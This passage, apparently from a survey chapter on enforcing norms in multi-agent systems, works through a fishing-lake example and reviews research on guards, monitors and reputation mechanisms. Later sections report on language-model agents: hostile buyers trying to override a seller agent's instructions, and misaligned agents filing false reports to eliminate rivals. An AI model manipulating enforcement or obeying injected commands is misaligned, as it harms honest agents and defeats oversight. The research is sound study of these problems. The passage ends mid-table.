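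In a later paper, *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (2022), Montes and Sierra use the Shapley value to measure how much each norm contributes to alignment. This measure from game theory averages what a norm adds over every order in which the norms could be introduced. Suppose that a catch limit alone raises alignment by 4 points, a duty to land all fish at the public dock raises it by 0, and both together raise it by 10. The limit adds 4 if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 7. The dock rule adds 0 or 6, so its value is 3, even though an authority that tested each norm separately would have rejected it as useless.

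Sometimes no setting of the norms serves every value. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023) treats each value as a separate objective and optimises them together, even when they are incompatible. It also covers groups of agents with different values. Methods of this kind commonly return a range of compromises, and someone must still choose among them. So far, the evidence for norm selection mostly shows that the computation works, not whether the people concerned would accept the selected norms. For example, *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* illustrates its method with a case study on the European Value Study, a survey of Europeans' attitudes.

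### Conflicts between norms and between levels of rules

An authority can exclude norms that always contradict each other, but many conflicts appear only in particular circumstances. A ban on night fishing conflicts with a duty to supply the hospital by dawn only when the hospital orders late. The usual remedy is to rank or weight the norms, and Murukannaiah and colleagues want the language used to express norms to include each norm's strength. Woodgate and Ajmeri note that the order of importance is difficult to determine. In this case the authority might rank the delivery above the night ban but below the catch limit, so that an urgent order excuses fishing in the dark but not overfishing. Twenty norms form 190 such pairs, and the authority will not have foreseen every way they can conflict.

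Rules can also conflict with higher rules, such as a human rights charter. King developed a framework called PARAGon to check for this automatically. It is built from rules of the form "A counts as B in context C", which he takes from the philosopher John Searle. For example, a piece of paper with certain symbols counts as money in the European Union. Such rules connect the concrete terms of a regulation to the abstract terms of a charter. PARAGon can then work out whether applying the regulation in some situation would violate the charter. King's case study covers three levels of European law on data retention, from highest to lowest: the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the Data Retention Directive, and a set of concrete regulations.

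Suppose the lake's charter forbids rules that deprive patients of food and requires every rule to let the stock recover. The authority adds that holding the hospital's agent to 10 tonnes during a shortage counts as depriving patients of food. The program would then report that the plain catch limit violates the charter whenever there is a shortage. PARAGon also looks for the smallest additions, deletions and changes that would make the rules comply, so that they stay close to what their designers intended. A repair that raised the hospital's limit to 15 tonnes would also have to lower the other limits so that the stock could recover.

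Such a check depends on the "counts as" rules that people write. If nobody had written a rule that the 10-tonne limit counts as depriving someone of food, the limit would pass the check.

### Revising a norm that everyone obeys

Some faults appear only once the system is running. Dell'Anna and colleagues give an example in which cars must stay below 15 km/h on a 10-kilometre road, but the designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on it. A car that obeys the limit needs at least 40 minutes, so full compliance guarantees that the system misses its goal.

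They define two main kinds of revision. A relaxation makes fewer courses of events count as breaches, and a strengthening makes more count. The road authority could relax its norm by raising the limit to 20 km/h, by applying it only in heavy traffic, or by ending it halfway along the road. Dell'Anna and colleagues also suggest cutting the fine from 10,000 euros to 5, so that more drivers break the norm. That might achieve the goal, but changing the norm seems better, because with a lower fine the authority would depend on agents ignoring its own rule, and cars that always obey would still arrive late.

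In the lake example, lowering the catch limit would strengthen the norm. To find out whether the fish stock needs a lower limit, the authority must record both compliance and the state of the stock. If every agent keeps to the 10-tonne limit and the stock still falls, the limit is probably too high, and heavier fines will not help. If the agents exceed the limit and the stock falls, the authority cannot tell whether the limit is right, because the agents have not followed it. If they exceed it and the stock recovers, the limit may be stricter than necessary.

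The hospital exception allows one agent more and the other three less, so it neither relaxes nor strengthens the norm. Dell'Anna and colleagues call this an alteration and warn that its effects are hard to predict. Their paper is a conceptual first step without experiments, and they assume perfect monitoring and a known link between each norm and the system's goals. Real authorities often don't know that link. For example, if disease is killing the fish, a lower catch limit may cost the owners income without saving the stock.

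### Perfect enforcement of a bad norm

The main objection to top-down enforcement is that an authority can go through all these steps and enforce the resulting norm perfectly, and harm can still result. Chopra and Singh describe a car manufacturer that listens to passengers' conversations to target advertisements. The manufacturer breaks no norm of the system, but the passengers lose privacy. Chopra and Singh also adapt a case from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in which a lender's algorithm uses no criterion related to race and yet rejects creditworthy black applicants. A regulator might find that the lender broke no fair-lending rule and was not negligent.

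Chopra and Singh conclude that the system itself can be at fault. Their example is Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*, who must either steal bread or let his sister's family starve. They blame the society that put him in this position. The hospital's agent is in a similar position if the catch limit has no exception. Their remedy is governance, in which stakeholders keep checking the norms and the results against their own values, and change the norms when either conflicts with those values.

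This view is in some tension with their description of a system's norms as "its ethics for all practical purposes". If the norms were the only standard, no system could have unethical norms. Presumably the further standard is the stakeholders' values, in which case a lot depends on who gets a say.

Murukannaiah and colleagues propose value-based negotiation to give stakeholders a say. Each offer is a complete specification of the system, and a stakeholder judges how well it serves their values, then accepts it, rejects it or makes a counteroffer. The hospital might offer to pay the other owners for the 5 tonnes they give up. Negotiation should expose many bad norms before anyone enforces them, but it protects only those who take part. Four owners who want quick money could agree to catch 15 tonnes each, and the total of 60 tonnes would ruin the lake for anyone who hoped to fish there later.

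Verification could catch that mistake, but only if someone has stated the right requirement. A program that checks whether the stock recovers would reject the agreement, while one that checks only whether the owners get equal shares would approve it. Murukannaiah and colleagues hope that verification tools will also reveal hidden bias, such as a phone agent that always puts safety before privacy. They present such verification and value-based negotiation as research challenges. One difficulty is that autonomous agents may violate any norm, so a tool cannot assume they will comply.

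Neither reply guarantees a good norm, so an authority needs more confidence in a norm that it makes impossible to break than in one that it backs with a fine. With a fine, the hospital's agent can still land 15 tonnes in an emergency and argue its case afterwards, but if the dock refuses the extra fish, the patients go without until someone changes the rule.

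## Making breaches impossible

An authority that does not want to depend on agents' choices can try to arrange the system so that no agent can break the norm. The system can be modelled as a set of states and the transitions between them. On the lake, a state records how many tonnes each boat has landed so far in the round, and a transition is one more landing. A norm marks some sequences of states as acceptable and others as breaches. Prevention removes transitions until only acceptable sequences remain, so a boat that has landed 10 tonnes has no transition to 11. Penalties leave every transition in place, so the boat can still go on to 11 or 20 tonnes, but its owner is punished for doing so.

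Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015), in *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, call the component that removes transitions a guard. It takes the system's history and returns the next states that remain open. A good guard allows all sequences that comply with the norm and only those, and it always leaves at least one next state so that the system never gets stuck. Because a guard uses the history, it can be less restrictive than a fixed ban. For example, the dock could refuse an eleventh tonne in an ordinary round but accept it from the hospital's boat after the hospital has certified a shortage.

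### Social laws

Transitions are easiest to remove before anyone has written the agents. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) considered a building with many mobile robots, each with a different programmer. If one person programmed all the robots, they would have to revise the programs whenever a robot arrived or left. If the robots negotiated whenever their paths crossed, they might have to negotiate at every step. A social law is a set of restrictions that all the programmers accept in advance. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, the robots avoid head-on collisions without a central controller or negotiation.

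The law must prevent collisions and still let the agents do their jobs, which a ban on all movement would not do. The designer starts with a description of what each agent can do in each state and which goals it may have to pursue. A law is a list of prohibitions of the form "in state *s*, do not take action *a*". It is useful if every agent can still reach each of its goals legally, whatever legal actions the others take. The designer must find a useful law or show that none exists.

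The plain catch limit fails this test if the hospital's agent may have the goal of landing 15 tonnes, because the agent has no legal way to reach it. The version with an exception for the hospital passes, as long as the other three agents never need more than 8⅓ tonnes in a round with a shortage. A designer could therefore discover the hospital's problem before fishing began, but only if they listed the hospital's need among the goals.

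Finding a useful law can take a lot of computation. A law either forbids or allows each action in each state, so a system with only 10 states and 4 actions has 2⁴⁰ possible laws, or about a trillion. Shoham and Tennenholtz show that the general problem is NP-complete, so a computer can check a proposed law fairly quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. They also identify conditions that make the problem much easier. The alternative is to write a law by hand for one kind of system, as they do for robots on a grid.

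The robots move on a grid of *n* rows and *n* columns. At each step a robot can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring square, and two robots on the same square have collided. For robots that cannot sense each other, the law prescribes a single circuit through all the squares. On a 4 × 4 grid, a robot goes left along the top row, moves down, goes right along the second row as far as the third column, moves down, goes left along the third row, moves down, goes right along the whole bottom row, and returns to the top along the last column. Every robot must move one square along the circuit at each step, so they never collide. A robot can reach any square within 15 moves, but reaching the square just behind it takes all 15, and on a 100 × 100 grid it would take 9,999.

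Robots that can detect others one square away can have a much better law. Shoham and Tennenholtz turn the grid into a network of one-way streets, in which rows alternate between right and left and columns between down and up. The first robot to reach a junction goes first, and in a tie the robot travelling along a column has priority. A more complicated rule covers movement inside the blocks between the streets. Under this law the programmers can choose their own routes, which can be close to the shortest possible. Better sensors allow the law to forbid less. The same is true of the lake, where a dock that can read a hospital certificate does not need to hold every boat to 10 tonnes in every round.

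These guarantees hold only if all the programmers obey the law. Tennenholtz (1998) later pointed out this assumption and noted that some laws may be irrational to follow when each agent has a different designer. The owner of a fishing boat gains 10 credits in a round by leaving the catch limit out of the boat's program. A social law by itself therefore prevents breaches only in a closed system, and in an open system something outside the agents has to remove the transitions.

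### Electronic institutions

In many open systems, agents act mainly by sending messages, such as bids, orders and payments. An authority that controls the channel can stop a forbidden message before it takes effect. Electronic institutions work this way. *Communicating Open Systems*, by d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, presents them as a computational counterpart of conventional institutions, which coordinate people.

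The designer of an electronic institution specifies roles, scenes and messages. A role, such as buyer or auctioneer, determines what an agent may do. A scene is a conversation for one activity, such as registration or an auction, and sets out which role may send which message and when. *Constraint Rule-based Programming of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, by García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, gives the example of a Dutch auction, where the price falls until somebody bids. The auctioneer's offer counts only if it comes at the correct point in the protocol. Participants then send bids, and the rules delete invalid ones, such as a bid that the agent cannot afford. If one valid bid remains, that bidder can win and is then obliged to pay.

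Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004), in *AMELI*, introduced software that runs such institutions. AMELI is middleware, a layer of software between the agents and the system that they share. It can interpret any institution specification, so the same software could run an auction or a fishery. Each agent communicates through its own governor, a program that belongs to the institution and has nothing to do with the ethical governors that designers put inside individual agents. A message passes through the following steps:

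1. The agent sends the message to its governor, which keeps an up-to-date copy of the institution's state.
2. The governor checks whether an agent in this role may send this message at this point in the scene.
3. If the message is valid, the governor forwards it to the program that manages the scene, and the state of the institution changes.
4. If it is invalid, the governor does not forward it, and the state stays as it was.

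The authority does not need to know how an agent works, because the agent can affect the institution only through its governor. On the lake, a boat might send the message "land 20 tonnes" in the landing scene. The specification can rule this out without an explicit ban, by providing no valid message for a landing of more than 10 tonnes.

The disadvantage is that agents can do only what the designers thought of. If the designers forgot the hospital, its agent has no valid message for requesting 15 tonnes. García-Camino and colleagues object to allowing only permitted actions, because a forbidden action can sometimes produce benefits that the designers had not foreseen and that outweigh the penalty. Their rule language lets a designer make some prohibitions unbreakable and attach penalties to others. The lake authority could make the 40-tonne total unbreakable but only penalise a boat that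 exceeds its own 10 tonnes. The hospital's boat could then land 15 tonnes if the other boats had left enough room within the total.

### Checking language-model agents before they act

AMELI requires agents to send messages in a fixed format. Agents built on large language models, however, write free text and use external tools, for example to issue refunds, and the people who deploy them cannot predict everything they will attempt. Several recent systems therefore check each proposed action against rules before executing it. According to *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026), one of these systems, AgentSpec, provides a special language for writing rules that can prevent or correct an action.

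Kaul and colleagues propose their own system, AgentBound, which checks three sets of rules and applies the strictest verdict. The rules are the agent's permissions, its owner's instructions, and the terms of the site where it is trying to act. For example, if an agent has permission to pay a refund but its owner requires a manager's approval, the agent must wait for that approval. The researchers describe a benchmark for AgentBound but report no results yet.

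In *Organizational Control Layer*, Shi, Mo and colleagues (2026) test a control layer that sits between a seller's agent and an online marketplace. The layer checks each proposed action against rules on roles, prices and privacy, then approves it, revises it, blocks it or refers it to a higher authority. In the experiments, the higher authority was a fixed rule that corrected the action. For instance, if the agent offered a price of 85 and the seller's minimum was 90, the rule changed the offer to 90.

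The researchers used a language model to write profiles of 50 hostile buyers. Some invented personal crises to force the price down, and others tried to take control of the seller's agent by telling it to ignore its instructions. Each negotiation lasted at most ten rounds, with a minimum price of 90 for the seller and a budget of 120 for the buyer. A seller's agent running on GPT-5.4 without the control layer broke at least one rule in 88% of negotiations and committed 205 breaches in total. With the layer it committed none, and the share of negotiations that ended in a rule-abiding deal rose from 12% to 96%.

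A separate experiment compared six arrangements on the same 50 profiles.

| Arrangement | Negotiations with a breach | Rule-abiding deals | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 94% | 6% | 3.08 |
| Rules stated in the prompt | 98% | 2% | 3.04 |
| Check on the minimum price only | 42% | 50% | 3.32 |
| Monitor that blocks breaches | 0% | 62% | 8.42 |
| Control layer without repair | 0% | 60% | 8.54 |
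| Full control layer | 0% | 94% | 3.08 |

Telling the model the rules did not help. Blocking alone eliminated the breaches, but negotiations took more than twice as many rounds and almost 40% ended without a deal. The full layer did better because it gave the agent a lawful offer to continue with.

Zero breaches in 50 negotiations is a good result, but it is statistically compatible with a true breach rate of up to about 6%, even with buyers of the same kind. Shi and colleagues also warn that indirect phrasing may get past checks designed for explicit violations. The hostile party was always the buyer, who tried to manipulate the seller's agent, so the tests do not show what would happen if the seller's agent itself tried to get round the check.

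Shi and colleagues do not report how often the control layer blocks acceptable actions. Their main test could not measure how often it obstructs honest business, because all 50 buyers were hostile. Some results suggest that such checks can be too strict. ToolGuard, a system that can only allow or block, stopped 71 of 74 proposals in a matched comparison, although the researchers do not say how many of these blocks were mistaken. Sellers also did slightly better without the control layer when the seller's minimum was close to the buyer's budget.

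The layer's effect on speed depends on the model. With GPT-5.4, the average negotiation time fell from 38.75 seconds to 18.51 because fewer rounds were needed. Dividing total time by the number of rounds gives about 7 seconds per round with or without the layer. Calculated the same way, the time per round rose from about 19.5 to 21 seconds with Gemini-3.1, and from about 27 to 30 with Qwen-3.5. A few seconds matter little in a negotiation over a purchase, but they could rule out such a check for agents that control a vehicle.

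### Why a check may have to look ahead

Checking each action just before it happens is sometimes too late. Suppose the hospital has certified a shortage and two norms apply: the total catch landed must not exceed 40 tonnes, and the hospital's boat must be able to land 15. The dock's software checks one landing at a time. The other three boats arrive first and land 10 tonnes each, which breaches neither norm. When the hospital's boat arrives with 15 tonnes, the dock has no acceptable option, because accepting it all brings the total to 45 and accepting only 10 leaves the hospital short. The dock should have stopped the other boats at a combined 25 tonnes, even though nobody had broken a norm by then.

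Alechina and colleagues show the same effect in a system with six states. One path from the starting state leads through two harmless states to a forbidden one, and another stays in harmless states forever. A guard that looks two steps ahead does not detect the forbidden state, so it allows the first path. One step later, the forbidden state is within range, but there is no other way forward, so the guard has to block every move and the system is stuck. A guard that looks three steps ahead blocks the first path at the start.

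With enough lookahead, a guard can perfectly enforce any norm against something ever happening, stopping every breach and nothing else, provided that some compliant course of action exists. For the simplest norms of this kind, the guard never needs to look ahead more steps than there are states in the system, because any longer path must revisit a state. If the path has reached no forbidden state by then, the agents can repeat the loop for ever without a breach. But looking that far ahead can take a lot of computation. If the agents have four options at each step, a guard that looks ten steps ahead may have to examine more than a million possible futures.

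For many norms, the designer can do most of this work in advance by listing the states that breach the norm and those from which every path leads to a breach. At run time the guard only has to check whether the next state is on the list, so one step of lookahead is enough. In the example, the list would include every state in which the other three boats have landed more than 25 tonnes. Alechina and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time grows roughly with the number of states times the number of transitions.

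This method is difficult to apply to many agents because the number of states grows very quickly with each one added. If each boat can land any whole number of tonnes from 0 to 20, four boats have 194,481 possible combinations, and five have more than 4 million. The method also requires a complete model of everything the agents can do. An authority may have one for a warehouse, but seldom for an open system, where a newcomer may be able to do something the model omits.

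A guard cannot perfectly enforce an obligation without a deadline, such as "report your catch eventually", however much lookahead it has. If it always allows one more step of waiting, the agent can wait for ever. If it forces the agent to report at some point, it rules out later reports that would also have complied. A deadline solves this logical problem but not the practical one. A guard works by removing options, and while a mathematical model can remove the option of waiting, software at the dock of a real lake cannot force a boat to report its catch. Prevention is therefore better suited to prohibitions than to obligations.

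### Enforcement at the physical boundary

The case for prevention is strongest when an authority cannot influence what the agents want. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, argues that sanctions work only to the extent that agents value what the institution controls. A suspension will not deter a boat whose owner plans to leave the lake next week, and a bad reputation means little to an agent that can return under another name. A check just before the actuator, the device that carries out a command, does not depend on the agent's values because it blocks any command that breaks a rule.

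Ghoroghi illustrates this with an office building on a summer afternoon. The grid operator offers to pay for a 120 kW cut in demand, and the building operator's agent proposes to deliver 150 kW by cooling the offices less. A fixed rule says that no occupied room may exceed 28 °C. The checking software predicts a peak of 27.5 °C, with a margin of error of 1 °C. Because the temperature could reach 28.5 °C, the software refuses the command and reports the reason. The agent then proposes a cut of 120 kW with some extra cooling beforehand. The predicted peak is now 26.9 °C, or 27.9 °C at worst, and the software accepts the plan 47 seconds after the original request. A fine would have penalised the breach only after the occupants had sat through the heat.

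Because of the margin of error in this example, the software blocks any plan with a predicted peak above 27 °C, including many that would have stayed below 28 °C. A smaller margin would stop fewer harmless plans but let more harmful ones through. Ghoroghi accepts that the check can make both kinds of error and wants agents to be able to appeal, which raises the question of who audits the checker.

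For this reason, Ghoroghi would block an action only when the harm is immediate, falls on people who cannot renegotiate, and is quick to check. The temperature ceiling meets all three conditions. An audit with later sanctions is enough for the building's carbon budget, because a single afternoon makes little difference to it and the forecasts are less certain. By the same reasoning, the lake authority might block catches that would ruin the stock within a round and leave minor breaches to an audit. These are proposals for research, and the building example uses invented figures.

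Some experimental evidence supports the claim that an external check works whatever the agents are like. In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) built a simulated mining settlement in which a central ledger compares every attempted act with the state of the world and refuses invalid ones. They left the ledger unchanged while they disabled parts of the agents' reasoning, restarted agents mid-task, replaced them with a language model, or gave them false information. Agents that believed the false information made 5,455 invalid attempts as a result, and the ledger refused them all. All 2,581 of the language model's claims to have completed a duty were true, so the check on such claims never had anything to reject.

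As Marsden and colleagues acknowledge, the agents in these experiments were mistaken or impaired, but they were not trying to get round the ledger. The experiments also show that refusing an action does not correct the agent behind it. The world stayed in order, but in each of three runs one false belief led agents to waste more than 800 attempts on the same impossible delivery, because their decision-making took no account of refusals.

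Ghoroghi's argument holds only if the check covers every route to the outcome. An agent's values cannot weaken the check, but they can give the agent a reason to look for another route. The building may be able to meet this condition, because its design lets commands reach the equipment only through the checking software. Kaul and colleagues make the same assumption for AgentBound and say that it offers no protection when an agent can act on outside systems without going through it. The condition is much harder to meet at a lake with a long shoreline.

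### A cap at the landing dock

Suppose the authority installs a gate at the dock that closes once a boat has landed 10 tonnes. An agent that catches 20 tonnes can land only half of them, so its owner earns 10 credits like everyone else. The authority does not have to work out how large a fine would deter this owner, or collect the money afterwards. However, the gate limits only landings, so if the agent throws the other 10 tonnes back dead, the lake still loses 50 tonnes in that round. In later rounds, the agent has no reason to catch fish it cannot sell, and the total falls to 40. A lock on the fishing gear would act sooner, but the gear belongs to the owners.

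The same gate stops the hospital's boat 5 tonnes short of what the patients need. The authority can program the gate to make an exception and hold the other boats to the lower limit of 8⅓ tonnes each, but the gate must then be able to tell a real hospital certificate from a forged one. If a greedy agent forges one successfully, it lands 15 tonnes while the others are held to 25 between them. The total is still 40, so the stock recovers, but the forger has taken 5 credits from the other three owners. It is simpler to let an official open the gate in an emergency and review the case later. This protects the patients from a rigid rule, but the lake then depends on the official's judgement.

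The gate has no effect on fish landed elsewhere. If one boat lands 10 tonnes at the dock and 10 more on a quiet beach, the dock's records show 40 tonnes while the lake has lost 50. The authority sees perfect compliance and a shrinking stock, which would normally suggest the limit is too high. If it lowers the limit to 7.5 tonnes, each honest owner loses 2.5 credits a round, while the cheat can make up the difference on the beach. More data from the dock will not reveal the mistake, so the authority has to check the beach, or at least compare the landings with an independent estimate of how many fish have left the lake.

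## Detecting breaches

An authority that cannot prevent every breach has to detect those that occur. This is called monitoring, and every penalty depends on it. In an open system, the authority cannot examine the agents' code beforehand, so it has to check their behaviour while the system runs or afterwards. The monitor's designer has to decide what it records, who operates it, and how much of the system it covers.

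### What to observe, and who does it

A monitor can record states, such as the weight of fish in a boat's hold, or actions, such as passing fish to another boat. Actions are usually harder to recognise from sensor data, and most research on norms in multi-agent systems has concentrated on states. However, different actions can lead to the same state. If a boat passes part of its catch to another boat on the way in, weighing the rest at the dock will not reveal the transfer, so the monitor must record the transfer itself to detect the breach.

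The data also needs interpretation, because a camera on the shore records video frames, while the norm limits fish landings. Software has to combine several short events (a boat stops, crates move, the boat leaves) into one landing before anyone can compare it with the limit, and each step can introduce mistakes.

A central monitor collects all observations in one place, where they are easy to compare. But if it breaks down or somebody tampers with it, detection stops everywhere. Distributed monitors share the work and can carry on when one of them fails, but they have to exchange information, which delays detection. On a lake with two docks, for example, a boat could exceed its catch limit by landing 10 tonnes at each, and neither dock's records would show the breach until somebody added them together.

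Full coverage is often too expensive. An inspector on every boat at 4 credits a round would cost 16 credits, 40% of the value of the permitted catch. Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi, in *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, treat this as a budgeting problem. They start from a set of norms to monitor and a list of possible monitors, each with a cost and a part of the environment it can observe.

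The authority could also ask the agents to watch each other, which takes few extra resources because they are already on the lake. But monitoring still takes the agents some effort, and an agent may gain by failing to report a breach or by inventing one.

### Breaches that look like compliance

Some norms are impossible to monitor with the available equipment, however carefully the authority uses it. Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, give a precise account of when this happens. They call one complete course of events a run, and define a norm *N* as the set of runs that comply with it. When a run *r* takes place, the monitor yields a set *m(r)* of candidates, which are all the runs that fit its observations. There are three possible verdicts:

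- breach, if no run in *m(r)* belongs to *N*
- compliance, if every run in *m(r)* belongs to *N*
- undecided, if *m(r)* contains runs of both kinds

A monitor is sound if every breach it reports is real, and complete if it reports every real breach. A monitor is sufficient for a norm if it is both.

Dock scales are not sufficient for a norm that limits the catch. A boat that catches 10 tonnes and lands it all at the dock gives the same reading as one that catches 20 and unloads half on a beach, so the verdict is "undecided" for both. The authority can still detect a breach if a boat lands 20 tonnes at the dock, because no permitted run gives that reading. It can never establish a breach of a ban on throwing dead fish overboard from the scales alone, because every forbidden run gives the same reading as some permitted run.

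Bulling and colleagues study in detail monitors that sort runs by whether they satisfy given logical formulas. Such a monitor is sufficient exactly when it can distinguish every permitted run from every forbidden one. Given a model of the system, a designer can check this before installing the monitor. The check is PSPACE-complete, as is standard verification in the underlying logic, and can be very slow for large models.

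Several weak monitors can be sufficient together, because combining them leaves only the possible courses of events that fit all their observations. Bulling and colleagues illustrate this with two cars that approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends. The car from the right has priority, and the two must never be on the stretch together. One monitor checks whether the right-hand car has already crossed when the left-hand car reaches the far side, but it misses breaches where both cars enter together and leave together. Three other monitors check what the right-hand car is doing when the left-hand car enters. One detects whether it is still waiting, another whether it is already on the stretch, and the third whether it is entering at the same moment. These three detect every breach only when combined.

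If extra monitors cost too much, the authority can change the norm to one it can check. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) gives the example of a 60 mph speed limit and a camera that can detect only whether a car is going faster than 70 mph. The paper's method weakens the norm to a ban on driving above 70, which the camera can check. Every breach of the new rule is also a breach of the old one, so nobody is punished unfairly, but drivers at 65 mph go unpunished. The method finds the weakened norm that misses the fewest breaches, although this can take exponential time.

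Weakening a norm is fair to the agents but may defeat the norm's purpose. If the dock's scales have marks only at 8 and 12 tonnes, the weakened catch limit is 12 tonnes. Four agents that know this could take 12 tonnes each, and the stock would not recover from a total catch of 48 tonnes. The authority could instead tighten the limit to 8 tonnes and announce the change. The total would then be at most 32 tonnes, which is safe, but each owner would give up 2 credits a round because the scales are imprecise.

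The authority may be unable to change the norm, for instance if it comes from a law or a contract. Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, propose algorithms that reconstruct the actions a monitor did not observe. On the lake, a survey might show that 50 tonnes of fish have disappeared in a round when the dock recorded only 40. If inspectors watched three of the four boats all day, the fourth probably took the missing 10 tonnes. This inference needs no new equipment at the beach, but it depends on the survey being accurate and on nothing else having removed the fish.

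### How many flags are right

The analysis so far assumes that the candidates always include the true course of events. A noisy camera or faulty scales can rule it out, and the monitor may then report a breach that never happened. How much this matters depends partly on how common breaches are.

Of 100 catches, say that 10 are in breach. The monitor detects 80% of the breaches and wrongly flags 5% of the other catches.

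| | In breach | Compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 85.5 | 87.5 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Only 64% of flags are correct (8 of every 12.5). If an authority fined every flagged owner, more than a third of its fines would fall on innocent owners, even though the monitor wrongly flags only one in 20 compliant catches.

The proportion of flags that are correct falls as agents behave better. If enforcement works and only 2 catches in 100 are in breach, the same monitor gives 1.6 correct flags and 4.9 false ones, so about a quarter are correct. The authority may think its monitor has deteriorated when there are just fewer breaches to find.

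One remedy is to check each flagged catch a second time and act only if both checks agree. With 10 breaches in 100 catches and a second check of the same quality, 6.4 correct flags and about 0.2 false ones remain, so 97% of the remaining flags are correct. But the authority now detects only 64% of breaches. The calculation also assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently, so weighing the fish again on the same faulty scales would not help.

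### Agents that report each other

These calculations assume that errors are accidental, but some may be deliberate if the agents supply the reports. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this with language-model agents in three simulated environments.

| Environment | What each agent does | Reward in each round | Agents | Source of the norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
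| Social media | Advertises an assigned product | Votes from 64 simulated users | 16, 32 or 64 | Meta's advertising policies |
| Chatbot | Answers the same request as a rival | 1 for winning a vote of five simulated users | 16, 32 or 64 | OpenAI's usage policies and terms of use |
| Fishing | Takes up to 100 fish from a shared lake | Number of fish caught | 4 to 20 | A United Nations code for responsible fisheries |

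Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds, and the researchers repeated every setting with eight random seeds. Half of the agents were good and half were bad. To make the bad agents, the researchers either fine-tuned a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments or gave a model one of three hostile prompts. The mildest prompt told the agent to win at all costs. Another added a hint that it could gain by getting rivals removed, and the most explicit told it to use reports to get them removed.

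Any agent could report another for breaking a norm. Under the simplest mechanism, a single report was enough to remove the reported agent, which then earned nothing for the rest of the simulation. A separate language model judged afterwards which agents had really broken the norms.

The bad agents broke more norms than the good ones, and they also abused the reporting system. In the social media and chatbot environments, the fine-tuned agents filed a much higher share of false reports than the good agents, although nobody had trained or told them to. One agent said it was reporting a direct competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". As a result, the mechanism removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones in these two environments.

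In the fishing environment, the fine-tuned agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this is because a fishing agent has a particular interest in removing those that deplete the stock, whereas an advertiser benefits from the removal of any rival, honest or not. If this is right, an authority should be careful about how it reallocates a removed agent's share. On the four-boat lake, dividing the share among the other three would raise each quota from 10 tonnes to 13⅓, so an agent would gain 3⅓ credits a round from a false report against an honest boat.

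Incentives did not restrain the agents with hostile prompts. Even those told only to win filed many false reports in the fishing environment, and the simulation collapsed within three rounds because most of the agents were gone.

The main pattern also appeared with a different base model, GPT-OSS-120B. The number of agents did not clearly affect the rate of false reports. However, the counts depend on the judge. The judge used agreed with a more expensive one on 81–89% of agents, but missed 20–24% of the violators that the more expensive one found. Some of the reports counted as false were therefore probably accurate. These errors are unlikely to explain the whole effect, since only the bad agents reasoned explicitly about using reports to eliminate competitors.

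### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt then compared five mechanisms that all rely on voluntary reports and punish by removal. The mechanisms differ in how reports lead to removal.

**Naive** is the mechanism described above, where any report removes its target.

**Checked** sends every report to a small language model, the verifier, which compares the target's recent actions with the norms and removes the target only if it finds a clear breach. The verifier has to be small because it runs often. Rejected reports carry no penalty, so a bad agent can file another in the next round.

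**Backfire** removes the reporter if the verifier rejects the report. This discourages false reports, but it also removes a good agent that makes one honest mistake.

**RepVote** gives each agent a reputation as a reporter. If the verifier has confirmed *v* of an agent's reports and rejected *f*, its reputation is

ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + f).

The constants α = 2 and β = 1 give a newcomer a reputation of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the target. When the score reaches 2/3, the verifier examines the target, the reputations of everyone who reported it go up or down, and the score returns to zero. One report from a newcomer therefore triggers a check, while an agent with a record of false reports must report the target several times or have others report it too.

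RepVote has a weakness that the researchers call reputation laundering. An agent can mix true reports with false ones and keep enough influence to do harm. One response is to multiply the count of false reports by a penalty factor *k*, so that a false report costs more than a true one earns:

ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + k × f).

**EscRepVote** goes further and makes each false report more expensive than the last. The first costs *k*, the second 2*k* and the third 3*k*, which gives

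ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + k × f(f + 1)/2).

For an agent with three confirmed and three rejected reports, and *k* = 3, the three formulas give:

| Update | Calculation | Reputation | Such reports needed to trigger a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric (RepVote) | 5 / (6 + 3) | 0.56 | 2 |
| Asymmetric | 5 / (6 + 9) | 0.33 | 2 |
| Escalating (EscRepVote) | 5 / (6 + 18) | 0.21 | 4 |

The difference grows over time. If half of an agent's reports are false, its reputation settles at 0.5 under the symmetric formula and 0.25 under the asymmetric one, but keeps falling towards zero under the escalating one. An agent that files 300 reports can keep at least a newcomer's reputation with up to 100 false ones under the symmetric formula, 42 under the asymmetric one and only 9 under the escalating one.

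Escalation also affects honest agents, because the penalty depends on the number of mistakes rather than their share of all reports. After 300 reports, an agent that is right 95% of the time will have filed 15 false ones, and its reputation will have dropped to about 0.44. This hardly matters in a simulation of 15 rounds, but a system that runs for years would probably need to let old mistakes expire.

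### Which mechanism worked best

To score a mechanism, the researchers tracked the share of violators and the share of compliant agents it had removed by each round. They plotted one share against the other and divided the area under the curve by the area that random removal would give. A score of 1 is therefore no better than chance, and higher scores are better. The table gives the scores for the fine-tuned agents and the three prompts, with the best in each row in bold.

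| Environment | Bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
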